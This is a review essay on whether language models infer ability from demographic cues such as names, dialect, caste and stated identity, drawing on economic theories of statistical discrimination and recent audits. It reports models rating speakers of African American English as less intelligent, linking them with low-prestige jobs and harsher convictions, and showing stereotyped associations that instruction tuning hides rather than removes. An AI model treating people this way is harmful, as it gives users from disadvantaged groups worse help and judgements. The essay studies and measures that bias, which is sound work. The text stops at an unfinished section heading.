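# Do Language Models Infer Ability from Demographic Cues?

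## What would it mean for a model to treat identity as a signal of ability?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People use them to explain homework, answer questions, mark essays and sort job applications, all tasks where it helps to know how able the person is. The model often receives little evidence of ability but a good deal of information about who the person is, such as a name, a school, a dialect or a mention of a disability. Researchers therefore ask whether models make a capability inference (an estimate of how skilled, knowledgeable or intelligent someone is) from demographic cues (anything in the text that signals the person's group).

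Suppose two students at the same Indian engineering college ask a model for help with the same calculus problem. One has well-off parents and went to an English-language school in a large city, while the other has poor parents and went to a Hindi-language school in a village. Neither has provided any marks or work, but the model gives the city student a dense technical explanation and the village student a plainer one. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on cases like this, using invented students whose profiles gave their background but no performance data. The reading level of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 US school grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles.

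Gupta and colleagues treat such differences as judgements of ability. To explain one of their measures, they imagine a model that picks an average difficulty of 2.1 out of 5 for students from the Scheduled Castes (an official Indian category for historically excluded castes) and 3.4 for students outside the reserved categories. They write that such a model "is inferring lower capability from caste alone". They may well be right, but the difference in averages is not enough to show it.

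### From cue to treatment

Identity works as a signal of ability only if four things happen in order:

1. The model reads a cue, such as "Hindi-medium school".
2. It infers a group from the cue.
3. It estimates the person's ability, at least partly from the group.
4. The estimate changes the treatment: an easier explanation, a lower mark, a rejected application.

An auditor can observe the demographic cue and how the model treats the student, but not whether the model estimated the student's ability, and other processes can produce the same output. A student schooled in Hindi may read English slowly, in which case plainer English helps and implies nothing about their ability in calculus. Reading-level formulas cannot distinguish these cases, because they measure things like word and sentence length, and a proof written in short words can still include every step. A model may also reproduce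 the simple style in which people usually write for village schools, without estimating anyone's ability. The wording of the request can also affect the output. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind, the model had to choose an explanation for a student about whom it knew one demographic characteristic, and a request like that encourages the model to base its choice on the characteristic.

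A model can change its output in response to identity without estimating ability. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that models respond to markers of race, gender and age in the way people phrase their questions. The models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants, which could reflect a lower estimate of their skill. But they also gave older users more conservative answers to factual questions and younger users more liberal ones, which a guess about what each user would like to hear would be enough to explain.

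Researchers can also ask a model directly to estimate a person's ability. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 16 of 19 models rated writers of African American English as less intelligent than writers of standard American English, and the difference was statistically significant for 11 of the 19. This shows that models will infer ability from dialect when asked, but not whether they do so unasked, such as while explaining calculus.

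### How the models work and how auditors test them

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its input is the prompt, which contains the user's message and often other text, such as instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier parts of the conversation, a CV or an essay. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting base model does little more than continue text. Pre-training reinforces any regularity that improves prediction, whether it reflects a fact about the world or a prejudice common among writers.

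After pre-training comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model further on requests paired with good replies, and usually on people's judgments about which of two replies is better. The instruction-tuned model answers questions and tends to avoid voicing stereotypes, though it may still have associations it learned in pre-training. Here, such a model's "belief" or "estimate" means something inside the model that changes with evidence about ability and affects the output accordingly. Neither word implies that the model has a mind.

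The standard test is the counterfactual audit, which changes the demographic cue, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, and records whether the output changes. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), a typical example, ran paired versions of emergency scenarios through eleven models, in English and in Mandarin, and tested whether the average classification differed between the two versions. It excluded refusals from that comparison and reported them separately, so that any difference in refusal rates between versions would still be visible.

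If the pairs differ only in the cue and the gap is larger than chance would explain, then the cue caused the gap, but we cannot tell from the audit how it did so. Economists who study discrimination by human employers have argued over the same problem for half a century, and they have worked out what an inference from group to ability should look like.

### Taste and inference

The older economic theory, which Gary Becker published in 1957, attributes discrimination to taste. Employers who dislike hiring or working with members of some group treat them worse for that reason, whatever their skill.

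Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described employers who have no such dislike but still discriminate. He compared them to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but the rule still makes sense if finding out about restaurants is hard enough and the traveller believes the hotel to be worse at least half the time. Similarly, an employer who cannot easily learn about each applicant may use race or sex as a proxy for traits the employer cannot see. This is statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because one takes group membership as information about an unseen trait. Phelps did not require the belief to rest on good data. It might come from the employer's own experience or from views then current in society.

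Kenneth Arrow developed a different version at about the same time. As Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Phelps takes the difference between groups as given, while in Arrow's 1973 model the groups start out identical and employers' expectations create the difference. Workers must invest in acquiring skills, and employers must invest in finding out who has them. If employers expect few skilled workers in one group, they offer its members less, fewer of them find training worthwhile, and the expectation comes true. Similarly, if a tutor gives one group simplified material for years, that group's test results may come to match the tutor's low expectations. A cue can therefore predict ability correctly because of how people have treated those who carry it.

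### The weighted average

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put Phelps's idea into the form that later work has kept. A test score equals true ability plus random error. If ability and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of a person's ability is a weighted average:

**estimated ability = (1 − r) × group mean + r × individual score**

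The weight r is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability:

r = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of error)

The value of r ranges from 0 for a worthless test to 1 for a perfect one. The formula pulls every score towards the group mean because an unusually high score is probably partly due to luck.

Suppose two people both score 110, and the evaluator believes that one comes from a group with a mean of 100 and the other from a group with a mean of 90. At r = 0.8, the estimates are 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 110 = 108 and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 110 = 106.

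| Reliability of the score (r) | Estimate, believed group mean 100 | Estimate, believed group mean 90 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 108 | 106 | 2 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The gap is always (1 − r) times the difference between the believed means. The top row corresponds to the two engineering students. Without performance data, the evaluator has only the group mean, so identity would carry the most weight even if the evaluator made no statistical errors. An audit that supplies no performance data tests only this case, and its results provide little evidence about what happens once a student has shown some work.

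The procedure can harm individuals even when the evaluator's beliefs are accurate. People whose true ability is 110 score 110 on average, but at r = 0.8 the evaluator's estimates for them average 106 if they belong to the lower-mean group and 108 if they belong to the other. Better tests shrink this gap, and only a perfect test removes it. Phelps ended the 1972 article by writing that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical." Aigner and Cain called the inequality "profoundly disturbing", but they declined to count it as economic discrimination so long as each group's average pay matched its average productivity.

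Gaps can also arise when the evaluator believes both groups have the same mean, if scores are less reliable for one group. Suppose both means are 100, but the score's reliability is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. A score of 120 then yields an estimate of 116 for the first group and 110 for the second, while a score of 80 yields 84 and 90. Strong performers in the second group are therefore rated lower than people with the same score in the first, and weak performers are rated higher. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes models of this type as cases where identical populations differ only in how they can show their talents to employers. Aigner and Cain thought it realistic to assume lower reliability for minority groups, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college admissions test, predicted college grades less well for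 Black students than for White students. An essay in a dialect that is rare in a model's training text might likewise be a noisier signal to the model. An audit that used only excellent essays would then find a penalty for the dialect, and one that used only poor essays would find a bonus.

### When the belief is false

Suppose the evaluator still believes the group means are 100 and 90, but the true means are equal. At r = 0.5 the formula still returns 105 and 100, and the whole five-point gap is now error. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues named this case in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019). The evaluator infers ability from group as before, but from a wrong belief about the groups.

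Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last, since an employer who misjudged a whole group would lose money to competitors who judged it better. Bohren and colleagues answer that many decisions bring little or no feedback, so nobody notices the mistake. Their account seems to fit chatbots better, because a chatbot that gives a student an easy explanation usually gets no feedback on whether the student could have followed a harder one.

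In an experiment by the same researchers, participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers and offered each a wage. The profiles gave each worker's country, gender and age, along with trivia such as favourite drinks and films, but no record of performance on the task. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. An analyst who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have to conclude that they disliked Americans. But when asked, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans would do much worse. After seeing the true averages, they moved their offers in the direction of the correction.

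Without the question about beliefs, the wage offers could not have distinguished dislike from false beliefs. Suppose again that r = 0.5. One evaluator believes that the group means are 100 and 90 and accepts anyone whose estimated ability reaches 105. Members of the first group then need a score of 110, and members of the second need 120. Another evaluator believes that both means are 100 but, out of dislike, requires an estimate of 110 from the second group and only 105 from the first. This produces the same required scores, so the two evaluators make the same decision about every applicant, and comparing their responses to matched CVs cannot distinguish them. Bohren and colleagues found that economists had mostly overlooked the possibility of false beliefs. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, seven tested for it.

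A language model's output can shift with a person's group independently of any estimate of that person's ability. This is the equivalent of a separate threshold for the group, although the model has no dislikes in Becker's sense. Instruction tuning might produce such a shift in favour of a disadvantaged group if the people who rate replies prefer leniency towards that group.

### Two predictions

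The formula makes inference from identity testable in two ways. The first uses individuating information, meaning evidence about the particular person, such as a test score, a piece of work or a job history. As this evidence improves, r rises and the gap should shrink towards zero. If the evaluator instead applies a separate threshold to each group, a gap remains even when the evidence is perfect. With a perfect test, the evaluator above with unequal beliefs would require a score of 105 from everybody, while the one with the dislike would still require 105 from one group and 110 from the other. A gap that persists despite excellent evidence therefore counts against statistical discrimination as its source. If the gap shrinks, that is consistent with inference from the group, but it does not show whether the belief about the group was true.

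*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) contains a small example of the prediction failing. In one test item about a grandfather, a grandson and an app, the stereotyped answer is that the grandfather struggles with technology. With no further context, the model gave that answer in three of four languages. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the grandson was struggling, but in Dutch the model still chose the grandfather. A model that weighed group membership against other evidence would have chosen the grandson, because the added sentence settles the question. Apparently, either the stereotype overrode that sentence or the model failed to make use of the Dutch.

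The prediction may not hold when treatment comes in steps. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) proves that better information can widen a pay gap when it changes the tasks to which employers assign people. To see how, take the numbers in the table and suppose a tutor gives the advanced explanation to anyone with an estimated ability of at least 105. With no score, the estimates are 100 and 90, and both students get the basic version. With a score of 110 at r = 0.5, the estimates are 105 and 100, and only the first student gets the advanced version. Auditors who record only the level of the explanation would see a gap appear, even though the gap between the estimates has halved, as the formula implies.

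The other prediction is that a model's reliance on a cue should match how much the cue predicts. Identity should make no difference when two groups have the same mean and equally reliable scores. If the groups differ, its influence should grow with the difference, but no more than the difference justifies. Testing this requires knowing how predictive the cue is, which is possible when researchers build the data themselves. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) compares a model's reliance with that of a reference learner, a simple statistical model fitted to the same examples.

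Outside constructed data, the true value of a cue is harder to establish because it depends on who is in the pool. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who is right about two groups in general but does not know that only the stronger members of one group apply. The same problem arises with the two engineering students. Children from village schools may do worse in mathematics on average than children from city schools, but an engineering college that selects by entrance examination has already rejected most of the weaker ones. A model that applied the national averages to these two students would be using figures that are accurate for schoolchildren in general but not for those the college admits.

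## How does a model learn who it is dealing with?

A model can treat a person's group as evidence of ability only if something in the prompt points to the group. The user may state it, and some chatbots save facts about their users and insert them into later prompts. Without either, the model has only implicit cues, such as a name, a dialect, earlier messages or the topic of the question.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four kinds of cue. They took requests for advice and signalled that the user was Black through a stated identity, a first name common among Black Americans, African American English, or an earlier conversation between a Black user and a chatbot. They then asked three models to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The models answered "Black" this often:

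| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Although instructed to give a best guess even from weak signals, the models rarely recognised a user's group unless the prompt stated it. Without any cue, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo-2 classified nearly every user as White, while GPT-5.2 defaulted to "unknown".

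### Names

Studies that focus on names report much higher accuracy. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 only the usernames and display names of 263 US users of the social network X. It got gender right for 94% of users and race for 69%. It chose the correct one of six age brackets for only 35%, though it was within one bracket for 77%. It got all three right for 23% of users, and for 49% when it was also given each user's self-description, three posts and photo. The gender figure is probably too high, because the annotators relied partly on first names to decide each user's gender and left out ambiguous profiles.

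Voter files allow a better test of race, since voters in some US states report their own race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports up to 84.7% accuracy for language models on samples from Florida and North Carolina, against 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surname and address. The models also sorted names in Indian land records into caste categories with 74% accuracy, so a model may be able to infer from a name alone much of what the invented profiles of Indian students stated outright. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports 90.4% accuracy for Gemini 3.0 Flash on the race of local elected officials in the US. But about 65% of those officials are White, which makes the task easier, and the model may have been trained on news coverage of some of them.

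Average accuracy hides large differences between groups and between models. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested whether models could infer the race of about 18,000 North Carolina voters from their names. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91% of the voters, and 79% of its labels were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89% of its labels were correct. It labelled only a quarter of the Black voters, and about two thirds of those labels were correct. In a mostly Western sample of political scientists, at least 97% of each model's gender labels were correct. But Haiku answered "unknown" for 92% of Chinese names in Latin script, many of which men and women share.

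These results also suggest why names had so little effect in the comparison by Tonneau and colleagues, who supplied only a first name. When Pipal and colleagues shortened full names to first names, the share of voters that Haiku labelled fell from 54% to 10%. How often Haiku answered also depended on the wording of the request, and with one wording it refused for 99% of names. A refusal therefore does not show that the model failed to associate the name with a group.

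### A single question

Some models will guess a person's background from a question that contains no demographic cue. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before going on a cruise. They asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, and counted how often it named a group instead of declining. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named one nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined.

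When models guessed, they mostly guessed that the user was male, White, urban, well off and highly educated. They guessed education especially readily. Qwen2.5-72B did so for over 95% of the questions, though it seldom guessed race or gender. This matters for capability inference because education is more closely related to ability than race or gender is, and a model that avoids the more sensitive categories may still infer how educated the user is.

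However, the prompt had asked for guesses, and adding an instruction to abstain removed most of them. To test whether models guess unasked, DAIQ compared three models' ordinary answers with answers written for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer in meaning to those written for the gender the model had guessed. But a model might produce this pattern without guessing. If most writing about a topic addresses women, an ordinary answer on that topic will resemble one written for a woman.

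A stated identity can also change what a model guesses about the writer's other traits. *Who's Asking?* (Panda, Hari et al., 2025), a companion audit of eight models, added a disability to the same kind of question. LLaMA-3.1 8B guessed that the writer was male for 83% of neutral questions but 64% of those that mentioned a learning disorder. Some models also guessed a low income more often when certain disabilities were mentioned. An audit that varies only disability may therefore pick up a model's response to the gender or income it associates with that disability.

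### Conversations

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested how much a model can infer from one real conversation. They used PRISM, which contains about 8,000 chats from 1,500 participants who reported their own backgrounds, and asked the model Kimi K2.6 to choose each participant's group in seven categories. It did better than always naming the largest group in only two categories: gender (58.6 against 49.8 out of 100) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). Models also infer English proficiency better than gender from student essays. For education, Kimi K2.6 scored 33.0, about the same as random choice and well below the 59.7 for always naming the largest group. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of two smaller models did not do well either.

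A model can infer more about a user from a long chat history. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users described their own demographics. LLaMA-3.3 70B then inferred country, gender and age from the rest. Its F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both wrong labels and missed members of a group, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Some users' countries were easy to infer because many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese.

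The model's errors are more relevant here than its successes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group. When explaining its guesses, it cited questions about software or finance as signs of a man, and advanced technical skill as a sign that a Nigerian or Pakistani user lived in the US or Britain. Here the model inferred group from apparent skill, rather than skill from group. If skilled users are more likely than average to be men, then by the rules of probability men are more likely than average to be skilled. A consistent model would therefore make both inferences, but models are not always consistent, and some of these guesses were based on the topic rather than on how well the user understood it.

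### Topics that stand in for groups

A conversation can change a model's advice even if the model does not recognise the user's group. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, health, law, politics and government benefits to the end of real conversations and recorded how three models answered. Some gaps between groups were statistically significant, but they were small. Where the salary gaps were significant, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. In the other areas, at most two answers in 50 changed. But recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

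The topic of the conversation predicted these differences best. Users who had discussed luxury travel received higher salary recommendations, and users who had mentioned tight budgets or a job search received lower ones. The salary questions already stated the job, education and experience, so an earlier conversation about hotels gave no further information about the user's skill. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma 3 12B's recommendations to them differed by an average of $1,677 if they belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. When they had discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,483 and $1,508. A different topic therefore increased the average gap by $173 to $194, compared with $4 to $25 for a different group.

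Topic varies with demographic group, though. Younger participants talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. Topic can therefore serve as a proxy for age without the model having to guess how old anyone is. It is only a partial proxy, because adding topic to the researchers' statistical model of the advice typically reduced the influence of the demographic variables by only about 15%. Ordinary use may look different, since the participants were paid to chat and the advice questions were unrelated to their conversations.

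### Do different cues for the same group have the same effect?

Auditors usually choose one cue, such as a name, and report the result as an effect of race or gender. This assumes that another cue for the same group would have given a similar result. Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption on 14.8 million prompts. They expanded a set of questions compiled by Kearney, Binns and Gal into 4,440 questions about whether to seek medical care, 5,000 about what salary to ask for, and 5,000 about whether someone's treatment of the user was illegal. The right answer never depended on race or gender. They placed names and stated identities in a line of stored "memory" before the question, and put earlier conversations there too. For dialect, a model rewrote the question itself in African American English, and a native speaker checked every component of the rewritten questions.

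For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. This gives a list of thousands of shifts for each cue. They then calculated the correlation between pairs of lists, which is close to 1 if the two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in similar proportions, and close to 0 if their shifts are unrelated. The averages were:

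| Lists compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different sources | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cue types | about 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Same race, different cue types overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White, same cue type | 0.98 |

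How a prompt signalled race therefore affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. Black and White users could still have received different advice despite the correlation of 0.98, because adding a constant to every number in a list leaves its correlations unchanged. Suppose that on three salary questions the Black names shift the recommendation by −$1,000, $0 and +$2,000, and the White names shift it by −$700, +$300 and +$2,300. The correlation is exactly 1, but the model advises users with White names to ask for $300 more on every question.

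The study's design probably affects some of these figures. The same no-cue answers are subtracted in every list, so chance variation in those answers makes the lists look more alike. The Black and White versions of a name cue also share the inserted memory line, which may alter answers whatever name it contains. The figure for dialect may be too low because each question had only one dialect version, whereas the name condition averaged over a hundred names per race from each list, which smooths out chance variation.

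The direction of the measured bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue indicated better outcomes for Black users and another indicated worse outcomes, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine. An audit that used a single cue would have contradicted the direction that most cues gave in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations. Names rarely did, although the gaps they produced were mostly close to zero.

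In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 10.5 million responses by seven models. Different cues led to different findings about which groups the models treated differently, and stated identities produced larger differences than subtler cues did. They describe their cues as highly correlated, but they correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts from a baseline. Answers tend to correlate highly under any cue, because when a question has an obvious answer, models give it whoever asks.

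### What else a cue carries

One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise the group from some cues much more often than from others. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, the race the model inferred usually predicted its answer better than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,240 depending on the race it inferred, but by only about $240 depending on the race signalled, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant.

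A cue also changes the language of the prompt. The dialect versions had a lower reading level than the original questions, while earlier conversations raised it. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and type of advice, even after the researchers accounted for race. OLMo-2 never classified a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its advice than in that of either other model. Its answers apparently changed with the wording, without any inference about race. However, the classification was a separate task, so it does not rule out that OLMo-2 detected the dialect in a way its labels did not reflect.

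An audit that finds no gap between Black and White names is weak evidence of how the model treats someone who writes in African American English. If the model does treat dialects differently, it may be responding to grammar, formality or reading level rather than race. Similarly, a different response to wording that women use more often than men may not be a response to gender.

### Identities that are implied but not named

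Instruction tuning may also teach a model to be careful with the name of a group but not with other signs of membership. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues tested this in *ImplicitBBQ* with short stories about two people. In one, an old man and a younger man try to recall a party, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. The story does not say, so the correct answer is "unknown". In the implicit version, the men become Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. Other cues included praying namaz (the Islamic daily prayer) for a Muslim and wearing a janeu (a sacred thread) for a Brahmin. The researchers kept a cue only if annotators agreed on which group it implied, and they dropped race because none of its candidate cues met this requirement.

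When the stories named the groups, eight models with downloadable weights correctly answered "unknown" 88% of the time on average. When the stories only implied the groups, they did so 27% of the time. The average bias score, which is 0 for no stereotyping and 1 for complete stereotyping, rose from 0.05 to 0.32, and the implicit score for caste was 0.59. The same models answered at least 93% of the questions correctly when the added facts were neutral, such as owning a blue pen, so the new format did not cause the difference.

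Three commercial models, tested on a smaller sample, did better but also lost accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 97% to 80%, Claude 4.5 Haiku from 98% to 69%, and GPT-5-mini from 91% to 42%. GPT-5-mini's average bias score on the implicit questions was exactly zero, but only because its biases cancelled out. It favoured the stereotype for region (0.36) and went against it for religion and gender (−0.19 and −0.18).

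When a story did contain the answer, implied identities made little difference. Excluding replies of "unknown", each of the 11 models was right at least 91% of the time, whether the story named the groups or implied them. The models relied on the cue mainly when the story lacked the answer, as the theory of statistical discrimination predicts for an evaluator without information about the individual.

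## Do models associate some groups with higher ability?

A demographic cue can change a model's estimate of someone's ability only if the model associates the group with ability. Learning to predict text could create that association. Suppose that in the training text, three in 1,000 descriptions of men include "brilliant", compared with one in 1,000 for women. To predict that text well, a model must treat "brilliant" as three times as likely in a description of a man than of a woman. It learns the same ratio whether the men had achieved more or the writers were more willing to praise men.

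People learn associations in a similar way, as Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The word "cause" often appears near words like "damage" and "illness", and people associate it with unpleasant things even though they rate it as neutral. Someone who often sees a group linked with low ability can likewise come to associate the two, even while rejecting the claim that the group is less able. Psychologists call the association implicit bias and the stated opinion explicit bias.

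Models may show the same split between overt and covert racism. Developers filter openly racist text out of the training data and then instruction-tune the model. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that both steps catch only the prejudice that people readily recognise. Web pages that mock African American English can get through the filter, and the usual human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat dialects equally.

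### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, with similar results. The prompts never mentioned race.

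The adjectives came from surveys, starting in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words describing ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked African American English most strongly with five adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the top five Americans chose for Black people in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers named African Americans outright, the models' adjectives were much more favourable, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive ones, such as "brilliant".

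The models also matched speakers to jobs. They were least likely to link African American English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most likely to link it with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's link with the dialect accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige across jobs. All the models also judged speakers of the dialect to have a lower IQ, which is the study's most direct evidence that models infer ability from dialect.

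A general dislike of non-standard writing does not explain these results well. The researchers ran the same tests on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and neither the dialect nor the errors could account for the stereotypes. Texts with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

However, the models also linked African American English with negative traits unrelated to ability, such as "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive", and they convicted hypothetical defendants more often when the only evidence was a text in the dialect (68.7% against 62.1%). They may have learned that writers say many kinds of unpleasant things about people who speak this way, including that they are unintelligent. Completing a sentence about a speaker is also a different task from helping one, since the model may only be predicting what a prejudiced writer would write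 next.

To see what human feedback changes, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that later training stops models from stating the association openly but doesn't remove it. However, the two models belong to different generations and may differ in other ways, so comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version would isolate the effect better. The association apparently persists in later models, since most of the 19 models in the 2026 study of text annotation also rated writers of African American English as less intelligent.

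### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

GPT-4 does well on standard tests of explicit bias. When a question about two people did not give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose between them 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 and seven other instruction-tuned models a less direct test. Each model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two group labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each word.

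In one response, GPT-4 gave five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl". The bias score adds the share of "girl" labels that went to humanities to the share of "boy" labels that went to science, and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means every label followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every label went against it. Coin flips would match the stereotype on at least ten of 14 words about 9% of the time, so this response is weak evidence by itself. But all eight models showed the same tendency over many prompts, and the models as a group showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

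Bai and colleagues then asked models to write short profiles of two people and recommend who should do each of two activities, such as studying science and studying humanities. The models again tended to follow the stereotype, though less strongly. When GPT-4 did both tests in a row, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high after a fully stereotyped word list as after a balanced one. That link may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4 could still see its word list when it made the decision, and the decisions resembled the word lists in content.

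The bias mostly faded when GPT-4 evaluated one person at a time. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100% of the time. Forced choices can reveal the direction of a model's bias but are a poor measure of its size. If a model rated men very slightly higher than women at physics and always picked the higher-rated candidate, it would give physics to the man every time. A tutor that used the same ratings to assess one student at a time would treat men and women almost identically.

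Pairing physics with "boy" could reflect who usually takes the subject rather than a belief about ability. Bai and colleagues also point out that a model without such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. Open ratings can also favour groups that stereotypes rank lower. In *MALIBU Benchmark* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated female personas above male ones on accuracy, reliability, efficiency and creativity, and rated Black and Hispanic personas highest on accuracy and reliability.

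### What happens when models reason first

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones repeated the word test with and without this reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times per model, and the average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
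| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning sharply reduced the bias of the OpenAI and Anthropic models but made no significant difference to the other two. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that reduction. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce bias across ten models. Their biases were strongest for race and socioeconomic status.

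Where reasoning helped, it seems to have done so by helping the models recognise a stereotype and avoid it. It greatly weakened the well-known association of men with careers and women with family, but barely affected associations with skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have other meanings. It also left associations with neutral words like "cause" in place. Those should have weakened too if reasoning had made the models rely less on learned associations in general.

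Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much reasoning a model uses for a pairing rather than which pairing it prefers. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words more slowly when the sorting rule goes against a familiar association. In their version, the prompt gives the model a rule, such as grouping men with mathematics and women with the arts, and the model sorts a single name. The researchers count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its reasoning, then repeat the test with the rule reversed.

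Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) wrote more when the rule went against the stereotype. On average, they used at least 14 more tokens for mathematics and about 6 more for science, depending on the model. Across all ten pairs of categories in the study, o3-mini used 53% more tokens when the rule went against the usual association.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite, using about 67 more tokens when the rule matched the mathematics stereotype. Lee and Lai suggest that safety training caused this, and the model's reasoning often referred to bias or the human test. But references to the test were more common under the rules that went against the association, where the model used fewer tokens, so safety training doesn't fully explain the result.

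Extra tokens show that a rule conflicts with a pattern the model has learned. They are not enough to conclude that the model judges women to be worse at mathematics, because all five models also used more tokens when they had to group flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones.

### Models playing a persona

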